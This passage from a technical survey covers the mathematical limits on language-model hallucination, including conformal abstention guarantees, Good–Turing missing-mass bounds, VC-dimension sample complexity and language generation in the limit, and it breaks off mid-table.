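3. Starting from the strictest threshold, the developer lowers it until the error rate plus the margin exceeds the target, and keeps the last threshold that passed. Stopping at the first failure avoids picking a threshold that passed by luck among many attempts.
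4. In use, the system answers when its score reaches the chosen threshold and otherwise declines.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1−δ, the true error rate among answers is at or below the target. With δ = 10% and 500 accepted answers, the margin is 5.5 points, so a 10% target requires an observed error rate of at most 4.5%. With fewer than 150 accepted answers, the margin exceeds 10 points, so a 10% target can't be guaranteed even if no errors are observed.

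Other conformal guarantees limit different quantities. Many ensure that a set of answers contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead controls the error rate among the answers given by systems that return one answer or none. According to *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026), earlier work bounds the joint probability that the system answers and is wrong. This guarantee is much weaker at low coverage, because a system that answers 10% of queries and gets half of those wrong meets a 5% joint bound despite a hallucination rate of 50% among its answers.

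*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes a filter that Mohri and Hashimoto developed for longer answers. It removes doubtful claims so that, with a chosen probability, all the remaining claims are factual. In the standard construction, the model's answer to each calibration question is split into claims, and each claim gets a confidence score. The developer records the highest score of any false claim in each answer, because a filter must remove everything up to that score to leave only true claims. With 99 calibration answers and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest of these scores. The filter keeps only the claims in a new answer that score above the threshold.

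This works because of exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration examples and the new one are equally likely to appear in any order. The new answer's highest-scoring false claim is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among the recorded scores, so it passes the filter at most 10% of the time. The filter may also delete many true claims. Even deleting everything satisfies the guarantee, because an empty answer contains no false claims.

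The assumption fails when users ask different kinds of questions from those in the calibration set. Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another. In the 16 transfers where the model's base error was above the target, the error among answers exceeded the target 14 times.

### How much coverage a guarantee gives up

A conformal guarantee puts an upper bound on the error rate, but it does not ensure that the system declines as few queries as possible. Suppose the mixed workload supplies 1,000 calibration questions, the target is 10% and δ is 10%. If errors occur at their expected rates, the 500 easiest questions have an error rate of 1% and a margin of 5.5 points, and the total of 6.5% meets the target. Adding the medium group raises the error rate to 8.1% with a margin of 4.3 points, and the total of 12.4% exceeds the target. The system therefore answers 50% of queries, although the optimal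 rule for a 10% target answers 82.5%. With 10,000 calibration questions, the margin shrinks enough for the system to answer 80%.

A better statistical method can also recover some of this loss. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error target. At strict targets, the margin described above certified 51 of them, one that accounts for variance certified 72, and a method based on sequential betting certified 80, all using the same answers and scores.

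Kotte also proves a lower bound on abstention. Let μ be the error rate when the system answers everything, α the target and c the coverage. Answered queries contribute at most αc to the overall error. Declined queries contribute at most 1−c, which would require every one of them to have a wrong answer. Therefore μ ≤ αc + (1−c), which rearranges to

1 − c ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

Across five models, the average error on the question-answering dataset NQ Open was 80.4%. A system with that error rate must decline at least 78% of the questions to reach a 10% error rate on those it answers. On TriviaQA, where the average error was 44.1%, the minimum is 38%. These minimums are converse bounds because they hold for every way of deciding which of the model's answers to withhold.

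For most systems, however, this bound is loose. A system attains it only if it can decline wrong answers without losing any right ones. On the mixed workload, the bound for a 10% target is 11.7% abstention, but the best possible rule declines 17.5%. Kotte attributes such a gap to how well the confidence score ranks answers, and notes that a better score can shrink it. Here no score can shrink the gap without new evidence, because nothing separates right answers from wrong ones within each group. An optimality proof must use the 17.5% figure, which depends on both the evidence and the base error rate.

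*Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) reports how many claims remain in practice when a model abstains to limit hallucination. Of 1,440 balanced claims about whether objects appear in images, only 18% remained when the hallucination rate was capped at 5%, and 40% remained with a 20% cap. If "balanced" means that half of the claims were false, Kotte's bound would allow up to 53% and 62%. The difference could come from a poor score or from images that do not settle the question, and we cannot tell which from these figures. Collecting more evidence from the image made the score better at separating true claims from false ones, which changes both the limit and the system's distance from it.

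### Questions that no program can fully cover

Even a system with complete information and unlimited memory cannot always answer a wide range of questions while guaranteeing that every answer is true. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) considers programs that must reply "yes", "no" or "abstain" to every question, and counts only wrong definite answers as hallucinations. A program that always abstains never hallucinates, so the problem is how many questions a program can answer without ever being wrong.

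In a consistent formal theory of arithmetic to which Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies, some sentences are provable, some are refutable (their negations are provable), and others are neither. One program can list all the provable sentences, and another can list all the refutable ones. But by a classical theorem, the two sets are computably inseparable, meaning that no program that always halts can accept every provable sentence and reject every refutable one.

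Therefore, no program can say "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on every other sentence. If one could, counting its abstentions as "no" would separate the two sets. Imamura's theorem extends this argument to harder classes of questions and more powerful idealised machines.

The program therefore has to abstain on, or get wrong, some questions that a finite proof would settle. There must be infinitely many of these, because a programmer could hard-code the correct answers to any finite list. The limit arises because the program must always stop and reply. A program that may run forever can search for a proof and a refutation at the same time, and it will eventually answer every provable or refutable sentence correctly, but it never replies on the others. The limit doesn't apply to some theories, such as Presburger arithmetic, which has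 addition but no multiplication and in which an algorithm can decide every sentence.

This limit comes from computation, because the axioms determine which sentences are provable and leave no remaining entropy. Imamura notes that the theorem covers the worst case and does not estimate how often real systems hallucinate. The affected questions could be very rare in practice, as with the diagonal construction, so the theorem does not fix any point on the error-coverage curve.

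## Error floors from facts that are rare in the training data

Fano's inequality and Chow's rule both require probabilities that nobody has for real queries. For arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays or what they ate for lunch, a developer can instead estimate an error floor by counting how often each fact occurs in the training data. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed the method, and Good published it in 1953 as a way to estimate the probability that the next animal observed belongs to a species missing from the sample so far.

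### Counting what the data missed

The missing mass is the probability that a new statement from the source of the training data is one that never appeared in the data. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of facts seen exactly once, divided by the sample size. Suppose a corpus contains ten lunch reports. Four describe one lunch, three describe another, and the other three each describe a lunch that no other report mentions. The estimate is 3/10, so about 30% of future reports should describe lunches that are not in the corpus.

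For a fact with probability p, the expected share of a sample of n reports taken up by single appearances of that fact is p(1−p)^(n−1). This is also the probability that n−1 reports all miss the fact and the next one states it. Summing over all facts shows that, on average, the estimate is exactly right for a corpus of n−1 reports and at most 1/n too high for the full corpus of n. Ten reports are far too few for a reliable estimate. With 10 million, the estimate is within 0.16 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability, whatever the distribution, according to a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues take from earlier statistical work.

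More data does not necessarily eliminate singletons, the facts seen only once. Kalai and Vempala note that in many power-law distributions a constant fraction of entities appear exactly once, even as datasets grow. But this is a fraction of the distinct entities, while the Good–Turing estimate divides the number of singletons by the sample size, so the estimate can still fall. If the number of distinct facts grows with the square root of the corpus size and half of them are always singletons, a corpus 100 times larger has a tenth of the singleton rate.

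### A world drawn at random

Kalai and Vempala's theorem turns missing mass into a floor on hallucination. Its model of the world has three stages:

1. Chance picks a distribution p over statements. Every statement with positive probability under p is a fact, and all others are false.
2. The corpus consists of n documents drawn independently from p, with at most one fact in each. It therefore contains no errors.
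3. A learning algorithm of any kind turns the corpus into a model g, which generates statements without a prompt. Its hallucination rate is the total probability that it gives to false statements.

Two assumptions make unseen facts hard to find. The first is that there are at most K facts, far fewer than the number of unseen statements, |U|. The second, called regular facts, is that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the corpus. Each unseen statement is then true with probability at most K/|U|, which is one in a million if there are a million facts and a trillion unseen statements.

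The theorem also relies on a definition of calibration. A model is calibrated if, for each group of statements to which it gives equal probability, its total probability for the group matches the group's total under p. Suppose the seen facts carry 80% of the true probability and the unseen facts 20%. A model that spreads 80% evenly over the seen facts and 20% evenly over the trillion unseen statements is calibrated, although nearly all of that 20% lands on falsehoods. A model that only repeats seen facts is miscalibrated by 20 points, the amount of probability it would have to move to become calibrated.

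The theorem then states that, with probability at least 1−δ,

hallucination rate ≥ missing mass − miscalibration − error term.

The proof bounds the probability that the model gives to unseen statements. If the model is calibrated, this probability is close to the missing mass; otherwise, the degree of miscalibration limits how far below the missing mass it can fall. Almost all of this probability must go to false statements, because the model has no information about which unseen statements are true. The error term covers two cases. The model may, by chance, favour unseen statements that are true. Or a group may contain one very common unseen fact and many seen ones, so that a calibrated model spreads the unseen fact's probability over the whole group and moves some of the missing mass onto seen facts.

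The size of the error term depends on the assumptions about facts and their probabilities. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, restate the two versions of the bound in terms of K. If only regular facts are assumed, the error term is K(n+1)/(δ|U|). Assuming regular probabilities as well, so that every unseen statement has the same expected probability under p, reduces the term to 2K/(δ|U|). This second assumption excludes, for example, a world in which a claim about a president's lunch, if true, would be repeated much more often than one about a stranger's.

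Take K = 10⁶ facts, |U| = 10¹² unseen statements, n = 10⁷ documents and δ = 0.05:

| Assumptions | Error term | Floor for a calibrated model with 20% missing mass |
|---|---|---|
| Regular facts | about 200 | none |
| Regular facts and regular probabilities | 0.00004 | 19.996% |

A hallucination rate cannot exceed 1, so a lower bound that subtracts 200 is uninformative. In the proof, the n in that term stands in for the number of distinct facts in the corpus, which cannot exceed K. Replacing n with K lowers the term to 20 and stops it from growing with the corpus. The bound is still uninformative here, but with 10¹⁸ unseen statements the term would be only 0.00002. Kalai and Vempala's own version of the stronger bound starts from the singleton count instead of the missing mass, has slightly larger constants, and subtracts another 0.0017 for sampling error.

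In practice, unseen statements are rarely all equally likely. If a corpus records where someone ate on Tuesday, every other restaurant becomes less likely for that meal. Kalai and Vempala allow some statements to be up to r times as likely as the average, which multiplies the error term by r. With r = 1,000, this term lowers the stronger bound by 4 percentage points. If people eat the same lunch every day, r becomes so large that the bound no longer guarantees any errors. This is the right result, because a model can learn those habits.

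For arbitrary facts, the floor cannot be much higher than the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala prove this with an algorithm that spreads a total probability equal to the singleton rate evenly over the unseen statements and gives the rest to the seen facts. Its hallucination rate is at most the singleton rate, and with 10 million documents its miscalibration is at most 0.2 points with 95% probability. They describe the algorithm as neither efficient nor a good language model, but it only has to exist for the proof to hold.

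The bound also applies separately to each kind of fact, using that kind's singleton rate. Most articles and books appear many times in a large corpus, in citations, indexes and their authors' CVs, so few references are singletons. The theorem therefore does not explain why models invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause.

### Generating is at least as hard as judging

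In 2025, Kalai and colleagues derived a more general bound by comparing generation with a simpler task, deciding whether a statement is valid. The bound uses these quantities:

- V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with sizes |V| and |E|.
- p is the distribution of training text, which contains no errors, and p̂ is the base model, meaning the model after pretraining on text and before any later training.
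- err is the probability that the base model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the error rate of a classifier built from the base model ("iiv" is short for "Is-It-Valid"). The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Half of its test statements come from p, and the other half are errors picked evenly from E.
- A is the set of statements that the classifier accepts.

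The result is

err ≥ 2 err_iiv − |V|/|E| − |p̂(A) − p(A)|.

The last term measures calibration at a single threshold by comparing the total probability the model gives the accepted statements with their total probability in the training text.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. A false statement that the classifier accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the classifier rejects valid statements that make up a share m of the training text, they make up m/2 of the test. The model's total probability for rejected statements must then be at least m, less the calibration term. At most |V|/|E| of that total can fall on valid statements, since there are only |V| of them, each with probability at most 1/|E|, so the rest must fall on errors.

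Suppose 1,000 people's birthdays come up equally often, and the corpus contains 800 of them. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. A calibrated model gives 0.1% to each known birthday and spreads the remaining 20% over the 365 possible dates for each of the other 200 people. Each of those guesses has a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects them all, including 200 true birthdays, which make up 10% of the test. The calibration term is zero, so the bound is 2 × 10% − 0.27%, or 19.7%. The model's actual hallucination rate is 19.9%.

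No learning algorithm can avoid this kind of classification error on arbitrary facts. The trained model does not depend on birthdays missing from the corpus, so the proof can treat those dates as drawn after training ends. A balanced test gives half its weight to true dates and half to false ones, so a classifier that accepts every date or rejects every date for an unknown person is wrong half the time. Accepting only some of the dates does no better on average. Twice the classifier's error is then about equal to the missing mass, which recovers Kalai and Vempala's result. The 2025 version also covers prompts and answers of "I don't know".

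The reduction also applies to errors unrelated to rare facts. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it, so the probability it gives "her mind" is the same after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of". The same is true of "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common, at least half of the model's completions are wrong, however much data it is trained on.

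Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps the calibration term small. This term equals the slope of the training loss as the probabilities of all accepted statements are scaled up or down together. If it is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so a flexible model at a minimum of the loss should have a calibration term near zero. However, the loss in this argument is an average over fresh text from p. A model that copies its corpus has the lowest possible loss on that corpus but an infinite loss on fresh text, because it gives unseen facts zero probability. The argument therefore holds for models that predict new text well and does not cover those that only memorise.

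### Unseen statements without calibration

Das and Srivastava remove calibration from the argument. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability, g(U), that it gives to statements absent from its training data. Every hallucination is such a statement, because the training data contain only facts, so the hallucination rate cannot exceed the innovation rate. Under regular facts, it cannot be much lower either. Their first bound is that, with probability at least 1−δ,

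g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(δ|U|)),

where g(H) is the hallucination rate. The proof is short. Each unseen statement is true with probability at most K/|U|, so on average at most that fraction of g(U) falls on truths, and it is unlikely to be many times larger than its average. With the earlier numbers, at least 99.998% of the probability that a model gives to unseen statements falls on falsehoods, with 95% probability. The bound needs neither calibration nor regular probabilities.

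Their second bound is g(H) ≥ g(U)/(K+1), with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. The proof considers two cases. If the model gives no unseen statement more than 1/(K+1) of g(U), the K or fewer true ones receive at most K/(K+1) of g(U), and the rest goes to falsehoods. If it gives a single unseen statement more than that, the statement is almost certainly false.

The second bound fails less often, but it is far weaker. For a model with an innovation rate of 20%, it gives a hallucination rate of at least 0.00002%, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure. If we accept a two-in-a-million chance of failure, the first bound gives a rate of at least 10%.

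Das and Srivastava also convert these results back into missing mass. The better of the two conversions gives a floor of p(U)/(K+1), minus miscalibration and a negligible error term. With 20% missing mass and a million facts, a miscalibration of two parts in ten million cancels this floor. The bound shows that a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate even without regular probabilities, but it is too weak to estimate the rate usefully.

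These results assume that the model cannot tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. A model that has learned arithmetic can write "17 < 252,395" without having seen it, and can produce any number of new, true statements of the same kind, so for facts like these it can innovate without hallucinating.

### Systems that escape the bounds

A system that repeats only facts from its corpus has an innovation rate of zero and never hallucinates in this model. In the birthday example, its classifier makes the same mistakes as before, so twice the classifier's error is still 20%. But the system gives all its probability to 800 statements that make up 80% of the training text, so the calibration term is also 20% and the bound falls below zero.

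In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) run a similar check on a model that always answers "I don't know". The classifier rejects nearly every valid statement, but the calibration term is close to 1 and cancels the bound. A perfect model, whose distribution equals p, also satisfies the bound without hallucinating, because it classifies nearly everything correctly.

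Kalai and colleagues state this restriction themselves, in a passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". Das and Srivastava similarly conclude that, under these assumptions, a model avoids hallucination completely only if its innovation rate is zero. Most methods for reducing hallucination work on a base model's output or train the model further, and the resulting system need not stay calibrated or keep making statements that are absent from its corpus. A singleton rate of 20% therefore does not rule out a method with a 5% hallucination rate, or show that a method with a 20% rate is optimal.

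Missing mass does limit such methods once coverage is taken into account, as in the earlier example of a system that had stored only half of the birthdays it was asked for. If the corpus lacks 20% of the birthdays and the system has no other source, it can reach 80% coverage without error, but at full coverage 19.9% of its answers are false, whether or not it is calibrated. A search tool changes these limits, and Das and Srivastava suggest treating retrievable documents as part of the observed corpus, which leaves fewer statements unseen.

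### Singletons and hallucination in experiments

Testing the theorem requires knowing every true fact and how often each appeared in training, so experimenters build small datasets where both are known. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, took film records with six fields (actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year) and repeated each record a random number of times. By changing how uneven the repetition was, they could set the singleton rate anywhere from 0% to 100%. They then trained bigram models, which predict each field from the one before, on 10,000 sampled records and had each model generate 10,000 new ones.

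The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly, from about 0% with no singletons to about 50% when every record was a singleton. If Kalai and Vempala's bound holds, miscalibration at that upper end must be at least about 50 points, and Miao and Kearns did find that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. They also treated the bound as an equation and fitted its coefficients, but these varied widely between models and datasets. The experiments therefore support the direction of the relationship but do not give a formula for predicting a model's hallucination rate from its singleton rate.

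The second experiment changed calibration while keeping the singleton rate fixed. Repeating a small part of the training data, as little as 5% of the examples, made the model overconfident about those records and reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. Repeating all the data would not change a bigram model, because only relative counts matter. In tests on language models fine-tuned on biographies, the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. Developers usually remove duplicates from training data, and these results suggest that removing them everywhere may increase hallucination. The results also confirm that a system that never abstains can go below the floor for calibrated models by giving up some calibration.

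Miao and Kearns also propose a version of the bound for unknown p. It replaces miscalibration with a KL divergence, computed group by group, between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training sample. As stated, this version cannot hold for every model. A model that reproduces its training sample at the same frequencies has zero divergence, so the bound would imply that it hallucinates at about the singleton rate, although it never hallucinates. The groups depend on a model fitted to the same sample, which makes the match look better than it is. Measuring the frequencies on fresh text would avoid this problem. The experiments are unaffected, because Miao and Kearns knew p and used the exact definition of miscalibration for the values they report.

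Das and Srivastava repeated the test with 10,000 invented biographical records, each with seven fields. The innovation and hallucination rates were exactly equal. The researchers acknowledge that this might have been expected, since nothing in the records helps a model guess a new record correctly.

They then tried text with more structure, training models that predict each word from between one and six earlier words on 2,350 short customer reviews. Here a hallucination was a generated text that a judge did not accept as a review. With a human judge and with each of four language models as judges, the hallucination rate closely tracked the innovation rate. But this test measures readability more than factual accuracy. A capable language model could write thousands of new, readable reviews, with an innovation rate near 100% and almost no hallucination by this standard. Das and Srivastava say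 it is unclear whether the relationship extends to modern language models.

### When the best estimate matches no valid answer

*Are Hallucinations Bad Estimations?* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues for an error floor that does not depend on facts being rare. It starts from the fact that the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. If half of the valid answers to a question are close to 0 and the other half close to 10, this estimate is 5, which matches none of them. More data or a larger model would only bring the estimate closer to 5.

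They sort the valid outputs for an input into categories, such as pictures of cats and pictures of dogs. An output is a "δ-hallucination" if its probability, or probability density, is at most a pre-chosen cutoff δ in every category. (This δ is unrelated to the failure probability above.) They prove that for infinitely many distributions the loss-minimising estimator hallucinates in this sense.

Liu and colleagues also give a lower bound on how often this happens. They treat the centre of each category as random, and assume that the centres are independent, have the same expected position and vary widely enough compared with the spread within each category. The bound is a product with one factor per category. Each factor includes a measure of the shape of the centre's distribution, which equals 1/3 for a normal distribution, so the bound shrinks quickly as categories are added. They acknowledge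 that it is relatively loose.

The averaging argument does not carry over easily to language models, which assign a probability to each possible answer and usually sample from those probabilities. Liu and colleagues say their results also hold for cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, which is lowest when the model matches the true distribution of answers. But a model that samples from the true distribution would answer 0 or 10 in the example, never 5. This is the perfect model in Horokh and Rizzo's notes, and its hallucination rate is zero.

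The two accounts conflict because they define hallucination differently. If an open question has 1,000 equally good answers in every category, each has a probability of 0.1%. With a cutoff of 1%, all 1,000 valid answers count as δ-hallucinations.

The experiments do not settle whether the averaging effect causes false answers in practice. In one, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on 300 open-ended questions with two answers each, then measured how closely the models' answers resembled common wrong answers in TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. After four passes through the data, the resemblance score rose from 0.20 to about 0.25 for the smaller model and from 0.19 to about 0.21 for the larger one. The score compares strings of characters, so a true answer that shares most of its wording with a misconception would also score highly.

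## Error floors when the set of true statements must be learned from examples

Unlike strangers' birthdays, many truths follow patterns, and a model that has learned a pattern can state truths it never read. But training text mostly shows what is true and rarely marks anything as false, so a model that has seen too few examples may apply a pattern to cases where it doesn't hold.

### Learning without assumptions

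The no-free-lunch theorem of learning theory covers the case where the answers follow no pattern. Suzuki and colleagues' *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* uses a version in which a learner sees m questions with their answers, out of at least 2m possible questions with p possible answers each. For every learning algorithm, some assignment of correct answers gives an average error of at least (p−1)/(2p).

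The proof uses 2m equally likely questions, with each right answer drawn independently and uniformly from p possible answers. After m examples, the learner has seen at most half of the questions. On the others its guess is right with probability 1/p, so its error, averaged over all assignments of answers, is at least ½(1 − 1/p). Some assignment must therefore have at least this error. With 365 possible answers the floor is 49.9%, the same as for the system that had stored half of the birthdays it was asked for.

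Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, study the same obstacle for models that generate statements, and assume that every training example is true. They first consider a learner that must choose between two given models. Suppose the true statements could be either of two sets of 100, which have one statement in common. Each model picks uniformly at random from a different one of the sets. If every training example is the shared statement, the learner cannot tell which set is true. In at least one of the two cases, it picks the wrong model at least half the time, and 99% of that model's statements are false.

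A more informative source doesn't always help. In their main impossibility theorem, every statement one model can produce is true, but only a sparse subset of the other model's possible statements is. The source draws half of its examples from each model's true statements. Until an example repeats, the learner can't tell which model is which, and the sparse subset can be made large enough that repeats are unlikely at any given sample size. The learner therefore cannot reliably find the model that never hallucinates.

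A learner that may output any distribution can avoid an error floor by only repeating its training examples. To exclude that solution, Wu and colleagues require the learner to give unseen statements at least as much total probability as the source does. They also assume that the set of true statements belongs to a known class of candidate sets.

### How many examples the worst case needs

The size of such a class matters less than its flexibility, which learning theorists measure by the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). This is the largest number d of statements for which the class allows every combination of true and false. If 1,000 people have unrelated birthdays, the VC dimension is 1,000. Statements giving one date for each person can be true or false independently, but two dates for the same person can't both be right. If the statements instead say that a bridge can carry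 a given weight, and are true up to some unknown limit, the VC dimension is only 1, because no candidate makes a heavier load safe and a lighter one unsafe. After one example, a learner can state any number of new truths about lighter loads.

Wu and colleagues prove that for every d there is a class of VC dimension d for which a learner needs on the order of d/ε examples to keep its hallucination rate at or below ε. Their proof gives a lower bound of 3d/(128ε) examples when ε is small and the learner must succeed with probability at least 1−ε. For d = 1,000,000 and ε = 1%, the bound is 2.34 million examples.

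The hard class behind this figure contains one statement that is always true and two million uncertain ones, of which exactly one million are true. The source repeats the certain statement 89.3% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the million other truths. The calculation for 2.34 million examples goes as follows:

1. About 250,000 examples are informative, and they reveal about 221,000 different truths.
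2. The truths still unseen carry 8.3% of the source's probability, so the learner must give at least 8.3% to unseen statements.
3. About 1.78 million uncertain statements remain unseen, and one million of them are false. Nothing distinguishes them, so any unseen statement is false with probability 56%.
4. The learner's average hallucination rate is therefore at least 0.56 × 8.3%, or 4.7%.

An average of 4.7% is too high for a learner that has to stay at or below 1% with 99% confidence.

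The third step of the published proof wrongly puts the chance that an unseen statement is false at 3/4 or more, when the correct bound is 1/2 or more. Correcting this error and changing nothing else lowers the constant to 1/64, or 1.56 million examples. But when d is as large as a million, the number of informative examples hardly varies, and by the calculation above, 2.34 million examples are still too few.

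Wu and colleagues describe a learner that needs more examples than the lower bound by only a logarithmic factor. It keeps every candidate set that contains all the examples. It then considers the distributions that place at most ε of their probability outside each remaining set, and chooses the one that gives the most probability to unseen statements. The true set always remains a candidate, so the hallucination rate is at most ε. With on the order of d log(1/ε)/ε examples, the source itself very probably meets the same condition, in which case the learner gives unseen statements at least as much probability as the source does. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, and Wu and colleagues say that the procedure isn't computationally efficient.

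In a model named after Leslie Valiant, the learner receives examples and can also ask about statements it chooses. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) proves that a learner allowed m examples and m queries needs m to be at least (d−1)/9, or about 111,000 when d = 1,000,000.

These bounds need not apply to a particular task with the same VC dimension. Wu and colleagues give a class in which a huge set of statements is certainly true and any subset of d other statements may also be true. With a trillion certain truths and a million doubtful statements, the VC dimension is a million, as before. Yet a learner that picks uniformly at random from the certain truths never hallucinates, and nearly everything it states is new, even after a single example. An optimality claim for this class that relied on the figure of 2.34 million examples would be badly wrong.

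### Generation in the limit

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game without probabilities. An adversary chooses a "language", which here can stand for the set of true statements, from a list that both players know. It then reveals the members of that set one at a time, in any order, as long as every member appears eventually. After each example, the algorithm outputs a statement that the adversary has not yet shown, and it gets no feedback on whether the statement is true. The algorithm wins if, from some point on, all its outputs are true.

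Suppose the true set is either all the integers or all the integers from some unknown starting point upwards. No algorithm can be sure of identifying the set from examples. An adversary can show −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on until the algorithm guesses "everything from −1", then reveal −2 and continue until the algorithm guesses "everything from −2", and repeat this forever. The algorithm can still easily generate new members of the set by naming an integer larger than any it has seen.

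Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is possible for every countable collection, meaning one whose sets can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises the method. At each step, the algorithm discards the sets that contradict the examples and forms a chain from the rest, in which each set lies inside the ones before it. It generates from the last set in the chain whose number does not exceed the number of examples so far. Eventually the true set joins the chain permanently, and every later set in the chain is a subset of it, so the outputs are true. The time this takes can depend on the true set and on the order in which the adversary presents the examples. For a finite collection, some fixed number of distinct examples always suffices.

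### Hallucination against breadth

In the integer game, the winning algorithm never outputs anything below the smallest example, so if all the integers are true, it misses infinitely many truths. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their own algorithm first generates too broadly and hallucinates, then may narrow to an ever smaller part of the truth.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, show that the conflict is unavoidable for most interesting collections. They draw the examples at random from an unknown source and require breadth, meaning that the generator can eventually produce every unseen truth. If nobody can identify the true set in the limit, then no generator in a large class, which includes models that write one token at a time, can have breadth and avoid all falsehoods. The argument uses the fact that a program can check which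 statements such a generator can produce. If these were exactly the unseen truths, one could use the check to identify the true set, contradicting the assumption.

The paper's measure of error is all-or-nothing, however. A model that gives one false statement a probability of one in a trillion fails just as a model that produces only falsehoods does. Ordinary language models give some probability to every string, so they fail this test whatever their hallucination rate. The paper's positive results are also hard to turn into a figure, because when breadth is not required, the probability of failure after n examples can decrease as fast as C·e^(−cn), but C and c depend on the unknown source.

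Giving the learner false statements labelled as false removes the conflict for every countable collection. In the integer game, learning that −6 is false leaves only starting points above −6, and the examples soon identify the right one. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) describes how the learner can generate such negative examples itself. The learner samples from a hypothesis that covers all the truths but is far too broad. Because the truths make up so little of it, the samples are almost certainly all false, and the learner can use them as negative examples to find a narrower hypothesis that still covers the truths. Repeating this reduces hallucination further without giving up breadth.

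### A hierarchy of hallucination rates

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let the algorithm make mistakes forever and limit only their long-run share, which gives something that looks more like an error floor. For every rate β above zero, they construct a collection on which some algorithm keeps its share of false outputs at or below β in the limit and no algorithm can do better. These collections are all uncountable, because some algorithm makes only finitely many errors on any countable collection.

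A small case of the construction has an error floor of 50%. It consists of infinitely many boxes, each containing four statements. Exactly three statements in each box are true, and any of the four can be the false one. The algorithm is not allowed to repeat a statement.

- The algorithm can reach 50% by opening an untouched box and taking statements from it until none are left. The adversary reveals only one statement per turn, so the algorithm gets at least two from each box, and at most one of them is false.
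- The adversary can hold it to 50%. When the algorithm outputs its first statement from a box, the adversary decides that this is the false one and reveals a second statement from the box. If the algorithm takes the third, the adversary reveals the fourth. The algorithm has then made one error in two outputs. If it leaves after one statement, it has made one error in one. (The adversary still has to reveal the truths it skipped, but it can do so on turns so rare that they don't affect the rate.)

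The 50% floor is higher than the 25% share of false statements because the adversary decides which statements are false after seeing the output. If the false statement in each box were instead chosen at random beforehand, an algorithm that took one statement from each untouched box would be wrong 25% of the time. The floor is exact for the game, but a system could have a much lower error rate where the truth does not depend on its output.

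Collections also differ in how much breadth an algorithm can achieve. Panigrahi and colleagues put all possible statements in a fixed order and measure density, roughly the share of the truths, counted in that order, that the algorithm ever outputs. The best guaranteed density for countable collections is 1/2, because the adversary can present the other half as examples first. Among uncountable collections, every combination of a density up to 1/2 and a hallucination rate above zero is the best possible for at least one collection.

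Allowing an algorithm to hallucinate sometimes does not increase its breadth. If the true set may be any set of positive integers that contains all the powers of two, an algorithm can list powers of two and never err, but no algorithm can guarantee a density above zero, whatever its hallucination rate. In the extreme case where the true set may be any infinite set of positive integers, the adversary can prevent the algorithm from ever producing a true statement by always revealing a number larger than any stated so far.

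### When answers have deadlines

Countable collections can also have a nonzero error floor if the algorithm must produce important truths early. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) rank statements by preference and count the i-th truth only if the algorithm outputs it by a deadline D(i). They prove that for some collections, any algorithm that eventually stops hallucinating has a timely density of zero, no matter how late the deadlines are.

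Those collections contain nested sets, each a vanishing share of the union of the sets that follow it. For a long time, the examples may suggest that a small set contains every true statement. An algorithm that outputs only statements from that set misses its deadlines if the true set is larger, but one that outputs other statements hallucinates if the small set is the true one.

The hallucination rate needed after t outputs is about D⁻¹(t)/t, where D⁻¹(t) is the number of deadlines that have passed. With D(i) = i², this is 1/√t, or 0.1% after a million outputs. Timely density drops to zero if the rate falls faster than this, but an algorithm can reach a density of 1/2, the best possible, if the rate falls even slightly more slowly. That algorithm mostly follows a generator that eventually stops hallucinating, but occasionally risks a hallucination by outputting the next unused statement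 from one of a growing list of candidate sets. If deadlines grow only in proportion to i, no hallucination rate that tends to zero is enough.

Like Shannon's theorems, this pair consists of a converse and a scheme that nearly meets it. But both theorems concern how fast the error rate falls in the limit. They are consistent with a system making no errors in its first million outputs, or 500,000, so the 0.1% is not a floor for any finite test.

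### The diagonal argument and its limits

In its basic form, the diagonal argument makes each model on a list wrong on at least one input. To make each one wrong on infinitely many, the proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable* lists the models h₁, h₂, h₃, … and the inputs s₁, s₂, s₃, …, and makes the right answer to the i-th input differ from the outputs of the first i models. In this small example with invented outputs, the right answer is the smallest positive whole number that those models do not give:

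| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
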